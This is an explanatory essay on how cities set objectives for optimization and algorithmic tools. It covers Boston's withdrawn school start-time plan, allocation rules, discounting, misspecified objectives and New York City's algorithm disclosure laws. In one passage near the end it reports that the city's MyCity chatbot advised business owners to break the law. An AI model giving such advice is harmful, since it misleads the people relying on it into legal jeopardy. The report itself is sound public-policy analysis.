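Even a city with perfect records and no feedback loops would have to decide what its models should optimize. Boston's public schools faced this choice in 2017, when they used an optimizer to redesign bus routes and school start times. The district had last reorganized start times in 1990. It withdrew the new times about two weeks after the School Committee approved the policy behind them.

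### Boston's attempt to change school start times

One bus can serve several schools in turn if they start at different times. If three schools each need ten buses and all start at 8:30, the district needs 30 buses. If they start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, the same ten buses can serve all three. Boston staggered its start times for this reason, so some schools had to start early or late.

Boston Public Schools surveyed 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff members about school start times. The most popular start was between 8 and 8:30 a.m., according to the district's *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017). But there was no consensus. At one large elementary school, every possible time had at least one parent who liked it and one who disliked it. At public meetings, people also asked for later high school starts and complained that some elementary schools let out after 4 p.m.

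The district held an open contest to find a better system. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, won it, according to *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), an essay by the law professor Ellen Goodman in The Regulatory Review. Their program used optimization rather than machine learning, but the case still applies to learned models because officials had to specify its goals and how much each one mattered.

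The district wanted later high school starts, earlier elementary dismissals, a fairer distribution of start times among racial groups, good service for disabled students, and lower costs. Officials told the School Committee that these goals took priority over others, including "minimizing overall change in the system," according to a companion essay in The Regulatory Review. The researchers' program calculated how different start times would affect bus costs and the other aims. To move high schools out of the early slots without buying many more buses, the district had to move other schools into them, many of them elementary schools.

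| Measure | Old schedule | Proposed schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary students starting after 8 a.m. | 27% | Over 94% |
| Elementary students dismissed after 4 p.m. | 33% | 15% |
| Elementary schools starting at 7:15 a.m. | 6 | 29 |
| White elementary students starting before 8 a.m. | 10% | Just under half |
| Black elementary students starting before 8 a.m. | 31% | Just under half |
| Latino elementary students starting before 8 a.m. | 27% | Just under half |

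The first two rows come from *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), and the third comes from *BPS Parent*, an opinion piece by Karp, an opponent of the plan. The rest come from WGBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes for Elementary Students* (2017).

Whether the plan was fairer depends on which students one counts. Across all ages, the share of students starting between 8 and 9 a.m. would rise in every major racial group, to about 54 percent in each. Under the old schedule, only 39 percent of white students started in that window. Among elementary students, the racial gap would close because early starts would become common for everyone. This would be a success if fairness were measured only by the gap between groups.

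The plan would have changed start times at 84 percent of schools. Some elementary schools would have moved from 9:30 to 7:15, and their families would have needed to find and pay for more after-school care. Nearly 9,000 people signed a petition against the plan. The Boston NAACP, a civil rights group, objected that parents of color were more likely to have low-wage jobs with inflexible hours. On December 22, Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the new times, writing that they had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended," according to the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*. The district kept the new bus routes, which saved $3 million to $5 million a year, but gave up as much as $15 million a year in further savings.

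### Wrong objective or poor process

One explanation is that the district chose the wrong objective. It had considered limiting total change but decided that other goals mattered more. Families had arranged jobs and child care around the old schedule, and the plan gave too little weight to how hard it would be to rearrange them.

The other explanation is that the trade-off was sound but the district handled it badly. Joi Ito, then director of MIT's Media Lab, had co-signed an article criticizing the district but partly changed his mind after meeting the researchers. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito recalls that they showed a photo of the protesters, nearly all of whom were white, although only about 15 percent of the district's students were. Ito thinks people would have found the new schedule better overall if they had understood its purpose. The Regulatory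 Review similarly faults the district for asking people what they wanted in the abstract without letting them try out the model.

The photo is weak evidence about what most families thought, especially since the NAACP also opposed the plan. A better explanation of the trade-offs would not have helped a parent who had to leave work at 1:15. It seems more likely that the objective was incomplete and that the consultation failed to reveal it. The district's published results came from a survey question about how parents felt about various start times, not how hard it would be to switch from their current one. A parent could like an 8:30 start in principle but have a job that depended on 9:30.

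### How an allocation rule carries values

Boston had to distribute a limited number of convenient start times. Cities face the same problem with housing places, repairs and grants, and even a perfect score of each person's need doesn't determine who should get them. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two common allocation rules. Under strict ranking, the city serves everyone in the highest-priority group before moving to the next, and if there aren't enough places for a whole group, its members have equal chances. Under weighting, each group gets a fixed share of the places.

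Suppose there are three groups of 100 people, with high, medium and low need. With 150 places, strict ranking serves the whole high-need group and half of the medium-need group. Weights of 3:2:1 would instead give the groups 75, 50 and 25 places. The table shows each person's chance of a place under both methods, first with 150 places and then with 60 after a budget cut.

| Group | 150 places, ranking | 150 places, weights | 60 places, ranking | 60 places, weights |
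|---|---|---|---|---|
| High need | 100% | 75% | 60% | 30% |
| Medium need | 50% | 50% | 0% | 20% |
| Low need | 0% | 25% | 0% | 10% |

Under the weights, a high-need person is 1.5 times as likely as a medium-need person to get a place, both before and after the cut. Under strict ranking, a high-need person is twice as likely before the cut, and afterwards a medium-need person has no chance. But the gap between the high- and low-need groups shrinks under both rules, from 50 to 20 percentage points under the weights and from 100 to 60 under strict ranking. A city that reported only this gap could present the cut as a step toward equality.

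The rule also affects groups the city did not intend to rank, such as the residents of a neighborhood. Suppose half of the 300 people live in the north and half in the south. The north has 80 people with high need, 50 with medium and 20 with low, while the south has 20, 50 and 80. With 150 places, strict ranking serves 70 percent of northerners and 30 percent of southerners, a ratio of about 2.3. With 60 places, it serves 32 percent and 8 percent, a ratio of 4. The weights keep the ratio at 1.5 in both cases. Moon and Guha prove that under strict ranking such ratios can grow without limit as places become scarce.

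Strict ranking can still be the right choice. After the cut, it leaves 40 high-need people without a place, while weighting leaves 70. If high need means a gas leak and low need means a dripping tap, the city should fix the gas leaks first. If the groups differ only slightly, or the scores are unreliable, giving some people nothing is harder to justify. The model omits how much harm each person suffers without a place, so it can't show which rule is better.

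### How much the future counts

Decisions about sewers, schools and zoning also divide benefits between today's residents and those of later decades. Economists usually compare the two by discounting, which reduces a future benefit by a fixed percentage for each year of delay:

value today = benefit ÷ (1 + r)^t,

where r is the discount rate and t is the number of years. The table applies several rates to a benefit worth $1 million in year 30.

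| Discount rate | Value today | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $552,000 | Federal regulatory analysis under the 2023 rules, since revoked |
| 3% | $412,000 | Federal regulatory analysis, alongside 7% |
| 4% | $308,000 | California's own transport projects |
| 7% | $131,000 | Federal regulatory analysis and transport grants |

A project that produces this benefit and costs $300,000 now passes at a discount rate of 4 percent but fails badly at 7 percent.

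Two circulars from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the main federal discount rates. A 2023 revision of Circular A-4, which covers regulations, replaced its rates of 3 and 7 percent with a single rate of 2 percent, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. OMB rescinded the revision in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025) explains. That version requires agencies to use both 3 and 7 percent, according to OMB's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*.

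Circular A-94 covers federal spending programs. In April 2025, OMB's director revoked its 2023 version and reinstated the 1992 version (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*), which sets a standard discount rate of 7 percent after inflation for public investment. Caltrans, California's transportation department, lists 7 percent as the federal rate for a 2026 grant program, compared with 4 percent for the state's own analyses. OMB also publishes rates every year, but they do not apply to cost-benefit analysis of public investment (OMB, 2026).

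A 7 percent discount rate approximates what the money could earn in private investment, which is the argument for using it. Advocates of a lower rate argue that the health or safety of a resident 30 years from now matters as much as a current resident's, and that a high rate gives it very little weight. EDGI, an environmental advocacy group, argues that experts widely support 2 percent.

The time horizon can matter more than the discount rate. Boston's previous schedule lasted 27 years. If a new one saved $15 million a year for that long, the savings would be worth about $311 million today at a 2 percent discount rate and $180 million at 7 percent. Either figure is more than ten times the first year's savings, but families would bear much of the disruption in that first year. The plan therefore looks far worse over one year than over 27. However, the parents who rearrange their jobs in year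 1 are mostly not the parents who benefit in year 20, and a discounted total does not show this.

### Early measures of late outcomes

Officials can't wait 30 years to find out whether a plan worked, so they use early measures, such as San Francisco's 2027 check on building permits.

An early measure is useful if the decision affects the late outcome mainly through that measure, and if the relation between the measure and the outcome stays the same under the new policy. Permits meet these conditions fairly well as long as most owners who get one build. They would become misleading if owners started getting permits just to raise the sale price of their land.

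Suppose a city wants shade in 30 years and judges two planting programs by how many trees are alive after 2 years. The first plants 1,000 fast-growing trees, of which 950 survive 2 years and 200 survive 30. The second plants 1,000 slower-growing trees, of which 800 survive 2 years and 600 survive 30. The early measure favors the first program, which ends up with a third as many trees as the second. Survival after 2 years may be a good guide to how well one species will do, but here the choice of species also affects how many trees die after that.

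An early measure can also improve while something else that matters gets worse. Boston's earlier algorithm for assigning students to schools shortened their average trip, but a report found that it reduced integration, according to Boston Magazine's *An Algorithm “Diminished Integration” at Boston Schools, a Report Found*. Good schools were unevenly spread across the city, so sending children to nearby schools tied their opportunities more closely to where they lived. Shorter trips were a benefit but a poor measure of access to good schools.

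The opposite mistake is to reject a good plan because its drawbacks come before its benefits. Complaints about new school start times would arrive in the first week, while any effect on graduation would take years to appear.

### What happens to things the objective omits

In 2023, the school district in Louisville, Kentucky, hired a company to reduce its number of bus routes with AI. The routes fell from 730 to 600, and reports quoted in *AI bus route fail* (2023) called the result a "transportation disaster." If the remaining routes had to cover the same stops, each had about 22 percent more stops on average (730 ÷ 600 ≈ 1.22), and some probably had many more. The post argues that the fault may lie less with the AI than with what the district asked it to do.

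*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this problem mathematically. In its model, people value several attributes of the world, but the objective they give an AI system includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, improving one attribute eventually requires giving up some of another. The following example applies the formula from the paper's illustration, which is about online recommendations, to a school district.

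Suppose the district values bus savings, teenagers' sleep, stable family routines and affordable child care equally, so welfare is the sum of their four scores. Scores can't be negative, and their squares can't add up to more than 100, so each additional point uses more resources than the last. The optimizer's objective includes only savings and sleep.

| Stage | Savings and sleep, each | Routines and child care, each | Optimizer's objective | Total welfare |
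|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the optimizer makes everyone better off, because savings and sleep are so low that a small sacrifice in routines and child care brings a large improvement. Past the midpoint, the sacrifice outweighs each further gain, and total welfare ends up below where it started, even though the objective improves steadily throughout.

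Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimizer settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the objective will be at its lowest possible value. Under further conditions, total welfare can fall arbitrarily low, whichever attributes the objective includes. Roughly, these conditions are that changing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can get bad enough. The proof also assumes that the objective never changes and that the optimizer pursues it to the end.

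Cities rarely meet the last two assumptions. Budgets run out, councils change their minds, and in Boston parents stopped the plan before it took effect. A city may also start with so much waste that an optimizer can improve its objective for a while without sacrificing anything else. Boston's new bus routes may be an example, since the district kept them. The theory applies better to systems that run for years without review, or to programs that search thoroughly, such as one that tests a million land-use plans against a fixed reward.

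The simplest remedy in the paper is to prevent the optimizer from changing anything the objective omits, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. But Boston's school district would have had to know what its objective omitted, and it could hardly have moved a school's start time from 9:30 to 7:15 without changing family routines.

Another remedy is to update the objective regularly. At each update, people include the attributes where an extra unit of resources would do the most good, and the optimizer can make only limited changes between updates. In the example, they would start with savings and sleep and stop when all four scores reached 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this improves welfare if the optimizer doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can respond. Without the assumption about waste, the only way to guarantee that the system does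 no harm is to switch it off immediately. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) includes their paper among several that propose limiting how hard a system optimizes.

### Problems without an agreed definition

The theory assumes that a complete list of what people value exists and that the objective leaves some of it out. In 1973, Berkeley professors Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber made the more radical argument that planning problems are "wicked", partly because there is no definitive way to formulate them.

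*A Critical Pragmatism Approach for Algorithmic Fairness* (Gosciak, Levy and Koenecke, 2026) uses expensive housing as an example of a problem that people define differently. Some people blame a shortage of public housing, others a lack of vouchers for poor tenants, and others zoning that prevents construction. Each diagnosis implies a different solution, and residents who fear displacement may see loosening zoning as a new problem. Boston's planners could likewise have defined their problem as expensive buses, tired teenagers, unequal start times or the lack of after-school care. More data about any one of these would not show which definition was right.

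The two arguments lead to different advice. If the objective is incomplete, the city should look for what is missing. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the designer's task to writing a contract, where the parties also struggle to turn their intentions into workable terms. But the parties to a contract have at least agreed to deal with each other. If residents disagree about what the problem is, the city also needs a fair way to make a decision that many of them will dislike.

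Gosciak and colleagues look to planning theory for guidance on choosing an objective. Mid-century American planners treated their work as a science, using computational models and measurable goals, and urban renewal programs demolished entire neighborhoods and displaced low-income residents of color. Later theorists emphasized practical experience and public argument more. Drawing on this theory, the paper recommends that people who build algorithms question their framing of the problem as they work, hold public meetings for deliberation, listen for possible compromises while paying attention to who has power, and share accounts of what happened in practice.

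Their distinction between deliberation and consultation fits Boston well. The district held many meetings and collected thousands of opinions, but residents did not argue over actual schedules until officials had already chosen one. One weakness of deliberation is that the people who come to meetings may not represent everyone else. Ito mentions a possible remedy, deliberative polling, in which a representative group of residents discusses a policy for several days. Gosciak and colleagues describe their paper as theoretical and do not claim that their approach will solve fairness problems. They give reasons to expect better decisions from deliberation but do not measure whether it produces them.

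### Four safeguards and the evidence for them

A city can show officials or residents several measures side by side instead of combining them into one score. The best evidence for this comes from San Francisco's schools. In late 2020, the school district asked Delarue for help meeting a state law that required later start times. Delarue and Martin, who had both worked on Boston's plan, and their colleague Zhen Lian built a simpler program that produced a schedule in tens of seconds instead of 30 minutes, according to UVA Darden. Officials set their own limits by ticking boxes in a spreadsheet and explored thousands of good schedules. They could see how each choice affected bus costs, community preferences and disruption to existing routines, according to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025).

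Delarue, Lian and Martin report in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* (2026) that the district changed its schedule for all 133 schools in 2021, saving more than $5 million a year. Most of the elementary school parents and staff who responded to a survey a year later approved of the changes. But a student poster from Georgia Tech gives average satisfaction scores that differ by race, with 3.41 for Asian respondents, 3.24 for white respondents and 2.98 for African American respondents on what appears to be a five-point scale.

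San Francisco also had advantages that Boston lacked. State law required a change, and the pandemic had already closed the schools and disrupted families' routines. It is unclear how much of the success was due to the tool, because there was no similar district without it for comparison.

Officials, rather than parents, used the San Francisco spreadsheet, and researchers are now trying to involve more people. Georgia Tech's *Optimization Meets Participation* notes that districts usually ask for people's preferences before showing them any feasible map of school zones, and proposes letting people respond to actual maps. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) describes language-model agents that discuss schedules with people such as parents and report how each option affects several measures.

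Hard minimums and maximums protect people who could be badly affected even when the average looks acceptable. In one exchange in *Let's Have a Conversation*, a schedule for ten schools changes start times by an average of 11.5 minutes. The average would be the same if one school moved by 115 minutes and the other nine didn't move. During the Boston dispute, City Council President Michelle Wu said that no school should have to move by more than an hour from one year to the next. An optimizer can follow such a rule exactly, but if the objective only penalizes disruption, large enough savings elsewhere can always outweigh the penalty.

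California's start-time law is evidence that a hard limit can work. It bars middle schools from starting before 8:00 and high schools before 8:30, and San Francisco complied ahead of schedule while cutting its bus costs. But a limit can also create problems. Under Wu's rule, a move from 9:30 to 7:15 would take three years, so families might have to rearrange their lives three times.

The case for scheduled revision rests partly on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof, which assumes that people can tell which attributes matter most at each update. In practice, California's revisions of its index of disadvantaged communities corrected errors but also caused some places to gain or lose eligibility for funding although conditions there had not changed. Revisions also have to be timely, since an update every eight years does little to prevent harm that occurs within two.

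Reversible steps let a city learn from a mistake before it becomes permanent. Boston could abandon its planned start times with little disruption to families because it had announced them nine months before they would take effect. Cities that cleared neighborhoods for urban renewal could not restore them. This comparison is the main evidence for reversible steps, since nobody has tested them against a faster approach in otherwise similar cities. The Regulatory Review suggests that phasing in Boston's plan might have helped the public accept it.

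Some decisions are hard to divide into small steps. Boston Public Schools warned that its shared buses made it difficult to change a few schools without changing the whole system. A short trial also shows only short-term effects, such as bus costs and child care problems. Repealing a rezoning doesn't restore the buildings that owners demolished while it was in force.

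## Who answers for the model: New York City's disclosure laws

Boston's parents could organize against the new start times because the school district had published them. Residents rarely get such notice when a city changes the order of its inspections or repairs, and they may never learn that a model was involved. New York City has been trying to fix this since 2018. By law, its agencies now report each year on the algorithms they use, and the city was supposed to open an office by June 2026 to assess those algorithms and handle complaints.

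### From a task force to the GUARD Act

New York's first attempt began with a 2017 City Council bill that would have made agencies publish the source code of their automated decision systems, as Chicago did with its restaurant model. The Council instead passed a weaker bill creating a task force, which met in 2018 and 2019 to recommend how the city should handle such systems. Some members complained publicly that the city had not told them which systems its agencies used. After the task force published its report in November 2019, Mayor Bill de Blasio created the post of algorithms management and policy officer.

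Local Law 35 then required each agency to report annually to the city's technology office on the algorithmic tools it used during the past calendar year. The office publishes the information. (The office's latest report dates the law to 2021, but an official quoted in citymeetings.nyc's *Local Law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools* (2024) dates it to 2022.) The law does not require agencies to test their tools for accuracy or bias. The city is stricter with private employers. Local Law 144, which the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes as the first of its kind in the nation, requires employers to get an independent bias audit before they use an automated tool to screen job candidates.

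In November 2025 the New York City Council passed the GUARD Act, a package of three bills. Route Fifty's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025) counted it as at least the third attempt in six years. The main bill creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability. According to the Council, a second bill requires the office to set minimum standards for agencies that develop, buy or use AI affecting the public, and a third requires it to publish a list of the AI systems it has assessed before deployment.

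The main bill passed 48–0. According to the summary in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024), the office will assess the risks of tools before agencies use them, run a website for public questions and comments, take complaints, and carry out "corrective action".

In 2024 an official from the technology office warned that an earlier version of the bill could unintentionally dismantle the office's existing work and would take over some duties of the city's human rights commission, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Feedback on Introduction 199* (2024). Darío Maestro, a lawyer with the advocacy group STOP, asked the Council to give the proposed office real enforcement authority, according to a summary in citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by Darío Maestro* (2024).

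### What agencies reported for 2025

Fifty-eight agencies took part in the annual reporting for 2025, and 19 of them listed a total of 86 tools, according to the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026). The total was 55 in 2024 and 31 in 2022.

Some of the growth comes from wider reporting rather than new tools. For example, the city comptroller's office took part for the first time and listed Google Translate, which it has used since 2014. The total also counts every tool equally, so the Department of Environmental Protection's one-time use of Google's Gemini to help design an app icon counts as much as the Fire Department's risk scores for every building in the city. The health department has the longest list, with 17 tools, but most analyze the genetic sequences of pathogens. Another searches Yelp reviews for signs of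 food poisoning and has received no data since January 2025.

City Planning and Transportation each reported one tool, and Environmental Protection and the Fire Department each reported five. Eight of these twelve tools relate to infrastructure, inspections, planning or emergency services.

| Agency | Tool | First used | What it does | Reported autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | ALARM | 2019 | Scores buildings for inspection | Informative |
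| Fire | Ambulance suggestions | 2007 | Ranks areas to search for an ambulance | Informative |
| Fire | Hospital suggestions | 2020 | Lists the closest suitable hospitals | Informative |
| Fire | Brush-fire cameras | 2025 | Detects smoke or fire above the treetops | Informative |
| Environmental Protection | FloodVision | 2025 | Detects street flooding on road cameras | Fully autonomous |
| Environmental Protection | Muffler cameras | 2025 | Identifies loud vehicles | Supervised |
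| Transportation | Midtown in Motion | 2011 | Adjusts traffic signals | Monitored |
| City Planning | Voice to Vision | 2025 | Summarizes residents' comments | Informative |

The last column describes whether a tool acts on its own, which is a poor guide to how much it affects residents. Staff can use or ignore the output of an "informative" tool. A "supervised" tool needs permission to act, a "monitored" tool acts unless an employee overrides it, and a "fully autonomous" tool acts without anyone's intervention. FloodVision is labeled "fully autonomous," yet its output is only one of several pieces of evidence that staff use to confirm where streets flood. ALARM is labeled "informative," although the Fire Department schedules inspections by its scores.

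### A score for every building

The Fire Department uses ALARM, a real version of the inspection list in the invented city with 1,000 apartment buildings, to schedule inspections among about 330,000 buildings. A machine-learning model estimates each building's chance of a structural fire from past incidents, housing characteristics and 311 data. The department combines this with an estimate of the risk that a fire would injure or kill someone, based partly on the building's characteristics and on felony crimes nearby. Each building gets a score from 1, the highest risk, to 9, the lowest. The department ranks buildings with the same score by number of residents, presumably putting those with the most residents first.

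This allocation rule contains a judgment about whose safety comes first. A building with 4 residents that scores 1 takes priority over a building with 60 residents that scores 2, but if both score 2, the building with 60 residents takes priority. If buildings were split evenly among the scores, each score would have about 37,000 buildings, so the number of residents could determine much of the schedule.

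The label is better than the one Chicago used for restaurants because a serious fire usually enters the city's records whether or not an inspector has ever visited the building. The model therefore does not depend on how strict inspectors are or where they have been. The inputs are more doubtful, since people in some neighborhoods are slower to call 311 and crime records depend partly on where the police patrol. The entry omits how much weight these inputs get, how accurate the scores are, and which neighborhoods get the most inspections. Outsiders had the code and data for Chicago's model, which allowed them to discover that it relied heavily on the inspector's identity. They could not find a comparable flaw in ALARM from a one-page description.

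### Ambulances, traffic signals and planning comments

The ambulance software is a successor to the 1970s fire models. It divides the city into small areas, estimates travel times between them, and ranks the areas by how quickly an ambulance could get from each one to the patient. One passage in the entry describes a single ranking for all hours, in place since September 2025, but another contradicts it by describing results that vary by time of day and day of the week. This matters in neighborhoods with bad rush-hour traffic, but residents would have to ask the department which passage is correct.

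Midtown in Motion uses radio sensors to measure congestion in the center of Manhattan and picks the timing of signals along the avenues. Its stated aim is to improve traffic flow for all modes of transportation, but its only listed input is the travel time of motor vehicles. That travel time is therefore a proxy for everyone's convenience. If a new signal plan makes pedestrians wait longer, the system does not measure their delay.

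FloodVision might help with under-reporting, because it doesn't rely on residents to call about a flooded street. But it can detect floods only where the Department of Transportation has cameras, so its records could have gaps of their own.

City Planning's Voice to Vision tool uses language models to tag and summarize residents' comments from two neighborhood planning processes, in Jamaica, Queens, and along White Plains Road in the Bronx. The tool is meant to show residents how their comments affected the plans, and staff review the results before publishing them. It may make planning easier to follow, but it doesn't predict what would be built after a rezoning and can't help residents check a housing forecast.

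The New York City Council's *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office* (2025) says that AI and automated systems have for years shaped "which neighborhoods receive resources." Some of these twelve tools do so for inspections, emergency services and traffic signals, but none is used to choose neighborhoods for rezoning or capital investment.

### What counts as an algorithmic tool

Agencies have to report a tool only if it meets three conditions. It must use machine learning, AI, predictive analytics or a similar method of data analysis. It must make or support decisions about policies or their implementation. Those decisions must materially affect the public's rights, liberties, benefits, safety or interests, including access to city services. The technology office illustrates the test with invented examples, five of which appear below.

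| Example | Reportable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A statistical model picks ten neighborhoods each quarter for mobile services | Yes | It meets all three conditions |
| Managers move staff between areas after looking at a dashboard of performance figures | No | Displaying figures is not the required kind of analysis |
| An online form applies eligibility rules from state law | No | The criteria are fixed in advance |
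| Researchers use regression to study bad outcomes and show the results to agency leaders | No | The agency does not build the results into its decisions |
| A model predicts which agency vehicles will break down | No | It has no material effect on the public |

Some influential methods could fail this test. If New York used Boston's methods for restaurant inspections, the random forest would clearly count, but the simple average of past violations might not, because it is closer to a dashboard than to a prediction. A hand-weighted index like California's might not count because officials fix its criteria in advance. A housing forecast like San Francisco's, which economists presented to legislators once, might be considered research instead. The vehicle example is also debatable if the vehicles are garbage trucks and a breakdown delays collection in one district.

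The test covers vendors' products, but their entries can be nearly empty. The Department of Social Services buys data on residents, including scores for how likely a household is to have children. For both suppliers, the report describes the training and input data only as part of the vendor's "proprietary processes." An agency may also buy software without realizing that it contains a predictive score, and so not know to report it.

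### Agencies that reported no tools

The Department of Buildings, the Department of Housing Preservation and Development, the Parks Department and the Department of Sanitation all reported zero tools. They may have complied with the law, and models may still affect their work.

The housing department built a model that scores buildings from 0 to 100 for the risk that landlords will harass their tenants, but it reported no algorithmic tools of its own. The city's disclosures list the model under the Department of Social Services, whose outreach unit has used it since October 2025 to decide where to knock on doors. The model combines regressions on violations, 311 complaints, eviction filings and building finances. Its developers did not hold back any data for testing, so its accuracy on new cases is unknown.

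The Parks Department's inspection dashboard and its work with researchers on slow tree reports may not count under the disclosure laws, because the city's examples exclude both dashboards and research that an agency doesn't build into its decisions. The reinforcement-learning program for Department of Buildings complaints was only a prototype.

Other tools are missing from the entries of agencies that did report. City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) describes AI software that the Department of Environmental Protection acquired to check videos of idling vehicles, and a Department of Transportation pilot that uses AI sensors to analyze street traffic. Neither appears in those departments' 2025 entries. The omissions could be innocent. For example, the software may have come into use later, or the sensors may only count traffic and not guide decisions.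 But the public can't tell, because agencies don't list the tools they considered and left out.

### The comptroller's audit and the overdue office

The state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, audited New York City's oversight of AI in 2023 and called it "incomplete and ad hoc." A follow-up found that the city had only partly carried out the audit's recommendations by April 2026, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city had written definitions of AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun assessing risks. It still had no complete inventory of AI tools, no consistent citywide standards and no formal process for the public to raise concerns.

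Much of the problem is that agencies report on themselves, and some risk assessments are voluntary. The technology office responded to the audit by pointing to the record number of tools in its latest report. But as with 311 complaints, the number can rise either because there are more tools or because agencies are more willing to report them. An outside check could show which is happening. For example, auditors could search the contracts of a few randomly chosen agencies for predictive software and count how much of it the agencies had reported.

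The GUARD Act is supposed to fill all three gaps, but its main office is late. The city budgeted $1.4 million for six employees, but in July 2026 City & State found no sign that the office existed. City Hall said it was moving ahead. No announcement of an opening has surfaced since, so it is unclear whether the office has started work.

Six employees would each have about 14 tools to cover from the existing list of 86 alone, and at least 20 of those came into use during 2025. Many of the tools, such as captioning software, need little attention, but a proper assessment of ALARM would require staff to examine its data, check its errors in different neighborhoods and find out how fire companies use the scores.

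### Learning about a model, contesting it and stopping it

Suppose tenants in the Bronx suspect that their blocks get too few fire inspections. They can learn from the city's report that the Fire Department scores every building, but the report does not give their building's score or compare districts. They could request the records under the state's Freedom of Information Law, but Council Member Gale Brewer said in 2025 that people can wait months or even years for city records. California, by contrast, publishes the score of every census tract.

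The list also arrives late. Environmental Protection began using its muffler cameras in January 2025, but the report that lists them did not come out until March 2026. A yearly list is adequate for a model that stays in use for a decade, but it is little help to someone who wants to object before a model first affects their street.

The tenants have no individual decision to appeal. A family that loses a housing voucher usually gets a notice, but no one tells tenants that other blocks came before theirs. The complaints process in the GUARD Act could suit them better than an ordinary appeal, because it concerns the city's use of a tool rather than a decision about one person. The office would need inspection and fire data for the whole city to judge such a complaint.

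It is less clear who could stop the model. The bill's summary does not specify whether "corrective action" includes ordering an agency to switch a tool off. Agencies can drop their own tools, and the Council can pass laws or cut budgets. City Hall can also act quickly. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the city's $500,000 MyCity chatbot "functionally unusable", and the city shut it down the next month.

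The chatbot had advised business owners to break the law, and it was easy to criticize because anyone could type in a question and see the answer. When ALARM wrongly scores a building as safe, the error isn't visible before a fire. Even then, one fire proves little, because the score estimates a probability. Finding such errors takes someone with the data and the authority to compare many buildings.

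### Courts and civil rights law

New Yorkers can ask a state court to overturn a city agency's decision as arbitrary through an Article 78 proceeding, generally within four months of the final decision. Someone who learns about a model from the annual list may therefore be too late to challenge last year's decisions, but can still challenge later ones. Judges also tend to defer to agencies on technical questions, as they did when residents sued over New York's fire companies in 1974.

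Anyone who claims that a city unconstitutionally discriminated by race must prove intent, as the Supreme Court established in *Washington v. Davis* (1976). A model designed for short response times or high hit rates rarely provides such proof, even if it consistently favors white neighborhoods.

Civil rights law offers another route through the doctrine of disparate impact, which covers policies that seem neutral but harm one group more than others without adequate justification. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars racial discrimination by recipients of federal money, including most cities, and federal agencies extended the ban to disparate impact through their own rules. Residents have been unable to sue under those rules since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), so they relied on federal officials to enforce them. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact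 enforcement low priority, and that December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules.

Housing is different because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act itself allows disparate-impact claims, and changes to agency rules cannot overturn that decision. Residents can still bring such a claim against a zoning policy, but they have to show that the policy caused the disparity. A rezoning that relied on a biased forecast is therefore easier to challenge in federal court than a biased list of street repairs.

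Lawsuits can also lead a city to use a model. Flint's plaintiffs could make the city bring back its model because a settlement already required it to replace the pipes. New York's residents have no comparable promise about how often someone will inspect their building or how accurate the building's score must be.

### Federal guidance and the European Union

No broad federal law governs how American cities use AI. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, and stop using it if it doesn't meet minimum requirements. These rules bind only federal agencies, though a city could copy them.

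The European Union's AI Act goes further and sets legal duties for listed "high-risk" uses. These include deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, setting priorities for emergency dispatch, and controlling the safety of road traffic or water supply. New York's ambulance software might well qualify if a European city used it. Software that lists buildings to inspect or neighborhoods to invest in does not clearly fit any of these categories. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest.

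The Act requires public bodies to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before deploying it for many high-risk uses. It also gives people a right to an explanation when such a system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them. That right would help someone denied a benefit by a city, but it is poorly suited to helping residents of a street where repairs always come last, because no single decision explains the delay.
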